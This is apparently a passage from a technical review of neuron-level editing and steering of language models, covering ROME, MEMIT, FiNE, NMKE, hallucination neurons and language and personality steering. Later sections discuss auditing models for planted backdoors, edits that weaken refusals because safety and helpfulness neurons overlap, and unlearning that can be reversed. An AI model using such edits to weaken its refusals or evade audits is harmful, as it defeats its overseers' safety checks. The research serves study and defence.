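ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes every neuron in one layer slightly instead of changing a few neurons a lot. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose the layer by causal tracing, which pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. They took this to mean that a middle MLP block receives a representation of the subject and retrieves facts about it.

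ROME treats the block's output matrix W as a memory. The list of neuron activations k is the key, and the block's output Wk is the value. To change the capital of Ireland, ROME proceeds in three steps:

1. It averages the neurons' activations at the word "Ireland" over about 50 short random texts that end with it. This average is the key k.
2. It searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Cork". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Ireland is a".
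3. It makes the smallest change to W, weighted by how the neurons usually behave, that produces v from k:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k) · k)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. Each column of W is one neuron's output vector, so the edit adds a different multiple of the vector Λ to each neuron's output vector.

If a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 1 on "Ireland", then, ignoring C, the edit adds 0.3 of the required change to the first neuron's output vector and 0.1 of it to the second's. On "Ireland", the layer's output changes by 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1 times the required change. On "France", where the activations are 0 and 2, it changes by 0.2 times that amount, and on "Northern Ireland", where they are 3 and 0, by 0.9 times. The edit therefore also affects other inputs that activate the layer in a similar way.

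Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they built for the purpose. Success here means that the new answer beats the old one, and locality means that the old answer still wins for other subjects where it is correct:

| Method, in GPT-2 XL | Success | Rewordings | Other subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
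| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge-neuron method barely worked outside BERT. ROME was the only method in the table that did well on all three measures. However, it edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, as Niu and colleagues found with Canada and Ottawa.

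ROME's successor, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With five layers, the first closes a fifth of the gap between the current and desired result, the second closes a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*). MEMIT also drops ROME's requirement that new facts fit exactly, and instead balances fitting them against keeping the old ones.

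### Edits that follow the subject

ROME computes its key from the word "Ireland", so the edit adds nearly the same vector whenever a prompt mentions Ireland, whether the question is about the capital or the currency. Only the penalty on the single prompt "Ireland is a" helps preserve other facts about Ireland.

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues had already found to be a poor guide to the best layer to edit. It cites *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) for the criticism that such methods depend too much on the subject and too little on the relation. In one example from Pan, Wang and colleagues, an edit changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. When asked where she was born, the model edited with ROME answered the Czech Republic, and the one edited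 with MEMIT answered Hungary.

CounterFact's locality test did not reveal the problem because it asks about subjects other than the edited one. Pan and colleagues used KnowEdit, a set of benchmarks in which fewer than 1% of the locality questions ask about a different subject. Nearly all the rest ask something else about the same subject.

### FiNE

Pan and colleagues' own method, Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing (FiNE), selects neurons by what they add to the old answer:

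score = activation at the last token of the prompt × (output vector · stored vector for the answer token)

This score is the neuron's direct contribution, as in the worked ablation near the start. Computing it requires no gradients, but it leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers. For each token of the old answer, FiNE selects the five highest-scoring neurons across all layers except the last three, which usually gives about 20 neurons per fact.

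FiNE then learns a separate vector to add to each neuron's output vector, leaving the gate and up vectors unchanged. Training stops after 50 steps or once the new answer reaches a probability of 90%. One penalty discourages other changes to the model's predictions within the prompt, and another discourages repetition of the new answer. In Llama 2 7B, FiNE changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME and 230 million for MEMIT.

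The main results for Llama 3 8B, on false facts from Wikidata, were:

| Method | Success | Subject's other names | Logical consequences | Reasoning | Subject's other attributes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1% | 23.1% | 21.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 21.2% | 34.5% | 41.9% |
| MEMIT | 99.1% | 72.6% | 20.7% | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 22.4% | 38.3% | 90.5% |
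| New fact and examples in the prompt | 61.8% | 60.3% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 67.7% |

FiNE more than doubled ROME's locality, and its edits succeeded at least as often. Portability improved mostly on prompts that used another name for the subject. On logical consequences of the new fact, FiNE scored about the same as the unedited model, while putting the fact in the prompt nearly doubled the score. FiNE also made the model's text somewhat more repetitive, and much more repetitive when Pan and colleagues allowed edits to the last three layers.

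The locality figure may be too favourable, because the neurons FiNE selects seem to be tied to the answer rather than the subject. For the Indian citizenship of the actor Pooja Hegde, the highest-scoring neuron in Llama 2 promotes "India", "Indian" and "Indians", none of which is specific to Hegde. The neuron probably also helps the model state the citizenship of other Indian actors, so changing its output vector could alter those answers too. In the Irish example, a neuron that promotes "Dublin" might be active on questions about Joyce's birthplace. A test with almost no questions about other subjects would miss this damage, just as CounterFact missed the damage from ROME.

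### Random neurons as a control

Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE on randomly selected neurons and left the rest of the method unchanged:

| Model | Neurons | Success | Subject's other names | Subject's other attributes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Selected | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | Random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Selected | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
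| Llama 3 8B | Selected | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

Random neurons worked almost as well for the edit itself in both Llama models, although they had failed completely in BERT. This is likely because Dai and colleagues added a vector of fixed size, whereas FiNE learns the vector it adds. A neuron with an activation of 0.05 can contribute as much as one with an activation of 5 if its added vector is a hundred times as long. An engineer with enough freedom to choose the vector can therefore write a new answer into neurons that had no part in producing the old one.

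The selected neurons had a clear advantage over random ones when the question used another name for the subject. They already promoted the old answer, so they were probably active whenever the model was about to give it, whichever name the question used. A random neuron has no such connection to the old answer, and a different name could easily change its activation.

Restricting FiNE to a single layer of Llama 2 also made little difference to success. Edits in layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 all succeeded at least 99% of the time. Locality rose from 80% in layer 5 to 95% in layer 25, so the choice of layer affected side effects much more than success.

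### Thousands of successive edits

Keeping a model up to date would require repeated edits, which cause small errors to accumulate. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' *Edit Less, Achieve More* (NeurIPS 2025), ROME succeeded on 96% of the first 10 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct but retained only 10% after 100, and MEMIT fell from 98% to 6%.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation, which they present as a falsifiable hypothesis. A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If an edit shifts the activations by 0.01, the change is trivial along a direction where their typical size is 1, but ten times the normal signal where it is 0.001. If successive edits shift the activations in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. Larger distortions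 were associated with lower success for MEMIT and ROME, though not clearly for AlphaEdit, a newer method.

AlphaEdit changes a layer's weights only in directions that a large sample of existing facts does not use. *Edit Less, Achieve More* proposes Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing (NMKE), which computes the same kind of update but applies it only to selected neurons in layers 4 to 8. NMKE scores each neuron on each prompt by estimating how much amplifying the neuron would raise the probability of the answer. It then selects two groups: "knowledge-general" neurons, which have a positive score on many prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which have a very high score on at least one.

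Entropy determines how many neurons NMKE selects. Here it measures how evenly the scores are spread over neurons, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four equal scores give 1, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 0.68. The more even the spread, the more neurons NMKE edits:

share of neurons selected = a × entropy + b

In the main setting, this share can vary only between 30% and 40% for general neurons and between 20% and 30% for specific ones. Counting both types, NMKE edits about 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 42% to 51%. It changes fewer weights than AlphaEdit, but it edits far more than a few neurons.

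The results on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, were:

| Edits so far | AlphaEdit: success | AlphaEdit: locality | NMKE: success | NMKE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 58% | 95% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 32% | 6% | 94% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 0% | 86% | 59% |

NMKE's advantage was very large in Llama 3 but small in other models. After 2,000 edits, it retained 90% of its edits in GPT-2 XL and 96% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 89% and 92% for AlphaEdit. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from AlphaEdit's collapse in Llama 3. NMKE also deteriorated, with accuracy on school maths problems falling from 64% after 3,000 edits to 40% after 5,000. Its locality on CounterFact was only 38% after 2,000 edits.

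Liu and colleagues interpret the general neurons as carriers of broad knowledge, but their own test gives reason to doubt this. Switching off the 10 most important ones in Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy on college biology from 37.5% to 4.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had started to produce brackets and stray symbols, so it could no longer answer questions, and the low score doesn't show that it had lost knowledge of biology.

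Other selection rules also work. Jiang and colleagues select neurons from the highest activation down until they account for a set share of the total activation, and report better results than ROME and MEMIT over successive edits. High activation is weak evidence that a neuron causes an answer, but it means that changing the neuron's output vector will affect the residual stream. *HiEdit* (2026), a layer-based method, learns to choose different layers for different facts, and gives examples of edits to Llama 3 8B that still worked after 20,000 successive edits.

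In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edit transcoder features instead of neurons and report little loss of general ability after 3,000 edits. The method doesn't change the model's weights, however. It stores each edit separately and applies it when the features active on a new question are similar enough to those recorded for the edit.

### Two claims about neuron edits

Papers on these methods tend to claim both that changing fewer weights protects other knowledge and that the selected neurons store the fact. The evidence for the first claim is considerably stronger.

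Even with random neurons, FiNE left 84% to 89% of the subject's other attributes unchanged, compared with 37% to 49% for ROME. When Pan and colleagues selected more neurons per token, locality tended to fall slightly and portability to rise. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) describes the same trade-off for neuron edits in models that process both images and text. Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison with a variant of NMKE that updated all the neurons in proportion to their scores instead of leaving the low-scoring ones untouched. After 2,000 edits, its locality was 19%, compared with 74% for the version that changed only selected neurons.

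Factors other than the number of weights changed also matter. FiNE differs from ROME in its training and in the token it works from, as well as in how many neurons it changes. AlphaEdit edits whole layers and nearly matched NMKE in GPT-2 XL, so restricting the direction of a change can sometimes protect other facts about as well as restricting the number of neurons. A cleaner test of the effect of the number of neurons would make the same edit with 20, 200 and 2,000 randomly chosen neurons in a layer, then with all of them.

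Successfully editing a fact through the selected neurons is weak evidence that they store it, since editing random neurons worked almost as well in two of the three models tested with FiNE. NMKE has no random control, but its results also changed little with the choice of neurons, so they too are weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Three ways of scoring its neurons gave success rates of 93% to 94% after 2,000 edits, and versions that edited only the general or only the specific neurons also preserved the model's abilities.

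What the neurons respond to suggests that each covers one part of a fact:

- **The answer.** FiNE's neurons promote words such as "India".
- **The relation.** Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, find that about 1% of neurons contribute significantly to a given fact, and that facts with similar relations often share them. An edit to Ireland's capital could therefore disturb other capitals. Their method fine-tunes only these neurons and adds training examples built around the relation to limit the damage.
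- **The subject.** *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons tied to particular people or things. The evidence is strongest in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the strength of the intervention was tuned separately for each subject, which may flatter the results.

This agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that models recall a fact through several neurons that represent related concepts. If so, no single neuron stores "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", and editing one of these neurons will tend to affect other facts that use it.

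An edit may not replace the original fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared successful and failed edits after they were made, by attributing the answer to individual neurons. When an edit succeeded, attention in the middle and late layers mostly promoted the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one. If the edit had overwritten the only copy of the fact, there should have been little left to suppress.

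### Free answers and inferences

Ren and colleagues tested eleven editing methods by having models write their own answers and another model judge the meaning of those answers. After successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ZsRE questions, AlphaEdit succeeded on 69% of the original prompts and 56% of rewordings, and its portability score was 9%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) closely reproduced the method's published success rate of 94% in Llama 3 8B, but it counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one. The two studies also used different models and numbers of edits, so the difference in measure may explain only part of the gap.

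Models trained to reason before answering were harder to edit. In a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a single edit gave:

| Method | Success | Rewordings | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 42% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 9% |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 85% | 84% | 42% |

An edited model often produced the right next token, then returned to the outdated fact in its reasoning or invented an explanation for the contradiction. The retrieval method, SCR, stores new facts as text and places the relevant ones in the prompt. It beat every tested method that changed weights, but it answered more slowly. Ren and colleagues did not test FiNE, NMKE or any other method that edits selected neurons, so it is unclear how well those methods would perform under the same conditions.

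The most persistent weakness of these edits is that models struggle to reason with the new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often answered the edited question correctly but struggled to use the fact in reasoning. Training a model on questions that required reasoning with the new fact worked much better, with portability 10% to 90% higher than that of the best competing method, depending on the dataset.

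The position of an edit may explain some of these failures. If an edit makes Cork the capital of Ireland, a model asked to name the river in Ireland's capital must first retrieve Cork and then recall the Lee. If it retrieves Cork only in a late layer, too few layers remain for the second step. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) identifies this as one reason why ROME fails on such questions. Writing the new fact into several layers roughly doubled accuracy from about 16%, a gain of 15.5 percentage points, but involved a trade-off with specificity and natural wording.

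Simple fine-tuning also works better than early comparisons suggested. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that a carefully designed version edits facts effectively and preserves general ability over large numbers of edits, while AlphaEdit does well in Llama 3 8B but not in the other two models tested. A neuron method that beats only ROME and MEMIT therefore has not yet shown that finding specific neurons is worth the effort.

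An edit also has to survive later changes to the model. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later training on unrelated data usually weakened edits. With 100 MEMIT edits in Llama 2, training a low-rank adapter lowered editing performance by about 10 percentage points. AlphaEdit's changes were easier to erase, possibly because later training can freely overwrite the directions it uses to avoid disturbing existing facts.

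## Steering behaviour through neurons, compared with other methods

Steering through neurons is easier to switch off or adjust than an edit, but other ways of steering a model take little effort. An engineer who wants answers in Hindi can ask for them, fine-tune the model on Hindi text, or add a vector computed from a few examples. Finding the right neurons is worth the effort only if steering through them works better than these methods or does something they can't.

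### Neurons chosen without training

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap test neurons as detectors and as steering vectors in models with public weights. The usual methods for both tasks require labelled examples or a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap instead use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, an automated description of it and a J-lens readout of its output vector.

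The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A search for "bomb" flags a history of the Second World War and misses a request that describes the device without naming it. A neuron's activation can reflect the surrounding text. A trained classifier can also combine many signals and use examples to set its threshold. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples of it.

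For steering, Shone and Dunlap used the neurons' output vectors directly. If h is the residual stream at one token and w is a neuron's output vector, the steered model continues from

h′ = h + c × w

where c sets the strength. In the worked example near the start, each unit of w raised a token's score by 0.4. Setting c to 10 would add 4 to the score and multiply the token's odds against unaffected tokens by about 55, ignoring later layers. The sign of c matters as much as its size. To promote the name "John", for instance, an engineer would have to subtract the "John" neuron's vector.

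These vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. A neuron that steers well probably does so because something close to the desired behaviour was already useful to the model, so the method may fail for a behaviour that has no such neuron. The number of neurons to choose from doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 442,368 neurons and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons' output vectors pointed in random directions, the one closest to a given target would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it.

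### Auditing fine-tuned models

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Some models had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

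Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining, so what researchers knew about a neuron before fine-tuning still helped to interpret it afterwards. Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find neurons behind the trained behaviours and to build auditing methods that detect a behaviour from the weights. They also used it to study models trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

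Neurons have the clearest advantage over simpler methods when an auditor doesn't know what behaviour to look for. Prompting exposes a backdoor only if the auditor happens to use the trigger, and computing a vector for a behaviour requires examples of it. Reading the changed neurons requires neither the trigger nor examples, but it does require the original model. The test cases are also relatively easy, because each contains a behaviour that someone planted on purpose, while a company's usual training changes many behaviours at once.

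### Pushing every neuron in one model

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when it is steered along each neuron's output vector separately, once forwards and once backwards. The model normally introduces itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, when steered forwards along the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

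These were very large pushes. The strength was

c = ± α × r / length of w

where r is the median length of the residual stream at that layer and α starts at 1.25. The first push was therefore 25% longer than the typical vector it was added to. When a reply was incoherent, the creators tried again with α at 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5. They generated about a million extra replies this way, so at least a third of the neuron and direction pairs must have produced an incoherent reply at full strength. A single neuron normally adds much less to the residual stream, so a persona is evidence of what an extreme version of its output does and says little about the neuron's everyday role.

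The replies are also somewhat unstable. Under strong pushes, about a third changed when only the batch, the group of prompts the computer processes together, was different. Clear personas were more reliable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in reruns with three batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human checked the labels.

The published method doesn't include a comparison with pushes of the same length in random directions, so some of the 34,220 personas might come from the size of the push and have little to do with the neuron. This is unlikely for the smallpox virus, since nothing in the prompt suggests disease, but a more ordinary persona could be a common result of disrupting the model. The method was also tested on only one prompt, so a neuron that changes the model's stated identity might affect an answer about cooking quite differently.

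### Language

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) introduced Neural FOXP2, a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They call the units they change "language neurons", but these are SAE features of the residual stream. They looked for features that were more active on a Hindi sentence than on its English translation and that made Hindi tokens more likely when amplified. They then steered the model along the main directions in which these features differed between the languages, and reduced a direction associated with English.

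They compared the full method with several simpler ones:

| Method | Score for Hindi as the default | Unwanted shift towards Spanish | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt asking for the target language | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Same number of random features | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Same method in other layers | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

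The Spanish column helps check whether the chosen features simply turned English off. If they had, steering towards Hindi should also have made Spanish much more likely, but it barely did. The random features are a weaker control, because the method pushes features according to how much they differ between English and Hindi. Most random features probably differ very little, so the random push would have been smaller as well as less well targeted.

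Saha and colleagues report that the method improves translation, question answering, inference and summarisation, but the overall task score in their main results fell slightly. The results therefore support a claim about which language the model uses, not how well it uses it. They also name Tang and colleagues' language neurons as a baseline, but the main table has no row for them, so it can't show whether features steer language better than MLP neurons do.

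A November 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B shows how easily the choice of language and the quality of the answer can be confused. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the idea that language-specific activity in the middle layers interferes with reasoning. They estimated a subspace that captures differences between translations of the same maths problems, then weakened that part of the residual stream while the model solved 250 school problems in each of 11 languages. They counted an answer as a joint success only if it was correct and in the language of the problem:

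| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Intervention with the highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Intervention with the highest joint success | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The second row has the highest accuracy, but some of the improvement came from the model switching to a language other than the one requested, and it completed the task as set less often than before. The best result for accuracy and language together was an improvement of 1.60 points, or 44 of 2,750 answers. This was the best of 37 configurations, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

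The interventions didn't remove the model's information about language either. After Punglia and colleagues completely deleted a subspace, new classifiers could still identify the language from the remaining activations more than 99.7% of the time. A direction can therefore be useful for steering even when it captures only part of what the model represents about the concept.

Prompting produced similar gains in accuracy without access to the activations. When Punglia and colleagues left the problem in its original language but gave the worked examples and answer cue in Chinese, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.42 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. Prompts can evidently switch almost all of a model's answers to another language. Neural FOXP2's prompt baseline therefore looks weak, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

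With another model, GLM-Z1, the researchers gave the examples in English and explicitly asked for an answer in the language of the problem. Accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.53% to 97.02%. The best subspace intervention in an earlier study had improved the same model's accuracy by only 1.52 points, though under a different protocol. A carefully written prompt is the baseline that other methods need to outperform on this task.

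### Personality

Researchers have also tried to change a model's personality through neurons, usually along psychologists' "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An earlier method, NPTI, changes between about 10,000 and 32,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct, depending on the trait and the direction of the change. *DPN-LE* (2026) attributes the loss of general ability after such changes to neurons that have several functions. For example, a neuron that promotes careful, qualified wording might help a model both sound conscientious and check its arithmetic, so raising or lowering its activation to change personality could also disrupt the arithmetic. The paper examines this loss with tests that include school maths and questions requiring several facts.

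The method in *DPN-LE* changes about 710 neurons per trait and direction. That is roughly 0.15% of the model's neurons, compared with nearly 5% for NPTI, a reduction of 96.7%. Changing fewer neurons makes the method less likely to disturb other abilities, but the remaining neurons aren't necessarily specific to personality and could include some of the most widely used ones.

*DPN-LE* also compares its personality and fluency scores with those of two prompting methods. This comparison matters because telling a model to be outgoing is easy and doesn't require changing any neurons. However, the paper uses the scores that NPTI's developers published instead of rerunning the method, so small differences between DPN-LE and NPTI could come from the setup.

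### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible answer that is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict one. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they measured its share of the MLP block's output at the words containing the answer:

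contribution = length of (activation × w) / length of the block's output

A neuron with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 2. If the block's output has length 40, the neuron's contribution is 2/40, or 0.05. Gao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, which usually made up less than one in a thousand of a model's neurons.

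In six models, classifiers based on H-Neurons identified hallucinations on new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Chance accuracy was 50%. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, in every model except Llama 3.1 8B (43% accuracy), on questions about things that don't exist. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream, or one based on the model's own confidence, would be a more demanding comparison than random neurons.

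To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful requests. The effects were modest and weren't always steady. They averaged roughly 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", and conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying them isn't enough for effective control.

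Some of this compliance is useful. A model that follows a misleading document will probably also follow a correct one that contradicts what it learned in training, and retrieval-based editing depends on that. Suppressing H-Neurons might therefore make a model worse at using retrieved facts.

#### Transfer to other kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the approach in five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). Classifiers averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in the others. Some scored below chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so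 it usually gave right answers the higher score.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their evidence doesn't establish this because the domains also differ in the task. The financial questions ask whether a sentence is positive or negative, the code questions ask whether a program is vulnerable, and the legal questions ask for the correct holding of a case. Zhou and colleagues found that changing only the format of a text can change many of the neurons that look important for it. Vaddi and Vaddi also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment.

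Results from question sets with more similar tasks fit this explanation. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on trivia questions in Gemma 3 4B. It reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on trivia. Both sets ask for short factual answers. However, a classifier trained on the biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on trivia, so a shared format doesn't guarantee a general detector.

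#### Suppressing the neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi intervened on neurons that were good indicators of a wrong answer in their tests. Setting these neurons to zero in three of their models changed the rate of hallucination within a domain by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had an even smaller effect, and intervening on random neurons also had almost none.

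Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing nine selected neurons significantly lowered accuracy on trivia, from 49.6% to 47.2%. If those neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so the effect of the selected neurons was only about 1 point larger.

The way Cavus and colleagues selected the neurons may explain this. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues steered only those with positive weights. A negative weight means a neuron contributes more when the answer is correct, so the suppressed set may have included neurons that help the model. Cavus and colleagues also required all ten answers to agree but labelled whole responses. They didn't check whether suppression damaged other abilities.

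The selected neurons weren't unique either. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier that is penalised for every extra neuron will keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can reverse the choice. Resampling the training questions gave sets of neurons with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69. A classifier with a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the original selection among its top neurons. This matters little for detection, because either neuron will do, but suppressing one of the pair leaves the other in place.

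### Prompts, fine-tuning and other steering vectors

The widest comparison of steering methods is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It tested whether methods could make two of Google's Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive. For detecting concepts, simple methods did best, such as difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. In the work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested, SAE features also did no better than a difference-of-means vector.

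Shone and Dunlap's vectors match trained steering methods without needing any training, which is impressive, but most of those methods did worse than a prompt in AxBench. An engineer might still prefer a vector to a prompt, because a user can argue with an instruction or tell the model to ignore it. A vector also stays at full strength in a long conversation, where a model may lose track of its instructions.

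A difference-of-means vector includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples used to compute it. If the refusals in a dataset are all short, a vector for refusal will also make answers shorter. A neuron's output vector avoids this kind of error because it doesn't depend on a set of chosen examples. However, it may fit the desired behaviour only loosely, and the neuron's description may be wrong.

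An edit that attracted wide attention in late 2026 turned out to be a version of the difference approach. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the maths performance of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed its MLP weights. The small model often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and used them to compute a direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is equivalent to steering along that fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations:

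new output = old output + (s · a) × d

Here a is the list of current activations, d is the fixed direction, and s determines how strongly to push. Much like a neuron, this edit combines a condition with a direction, but Astra provides the combination without requiring a search for a neuron that already has it. The edit worked even better when Wang and colleagues trained s instead of using Astra's version. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much better direction than the small model's own answers did.

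The contrast between neurons and learned features is less sharp than these comparisons suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that some of their features are almost copies of single neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both input and output directions. In late layers, these features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. They also reappeared more consistently than other features when researchers retrained the transcoder. Piotrowski didn't test steering, but steering with one of these features is nearly the same as steering with the matching neuron, except that it requires training a transcoder first.

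## Side effects, hidden knowledge and misuse

Changing a few neurons can make a model worse or less safe in ways that the people making the change didn't think to test for, partly because neurons often have more than one use.

### Damage to neighbouring abilities

If an edit adds a vector Δw to a neuron's output vector, the neuron's contribution at each token changes by its activation × Δw. An engineer who tunes Δw on text where the activation is 5 also makes 60% of that change wherever the activation is 3, whatever the text is about. This is probably one reason why changing the neurons for one relation affects answers about another, and why personality edits can reduce a model's general ability. These changes add up over thousands of fact edits.

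*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the key neurons for safety and for helpfulness overlapped considerably, while those for reasoning were distinct. Pushing the shared neurons towards the activations that suit helpfulness made the models less safe, and pushing them towards the activations that suit safety made the models less helpful. An edit that makes a model more willing to answer innocent questions could therefore weaken its refusals of dangerous ones. The paper puts safety neurons at about 5% of the total, which would be about 23,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

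Damage is hard to notice when the model remains fluent. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove 15 of the 18 facts they tested, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their study. When they changed the neurons involved in recalling that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Borges, another famous Latin American author. A user who didn't know the right answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

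A single average can also conceal a large loss. Suppose an engineer edits some neurons to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses, then tests the model on 1,000 exam questions:

| Test questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 50 | 80% | 40% |
| Other medical subjects | 150 | 80% | 78% |
| Everything else | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 80% | 77.7% |

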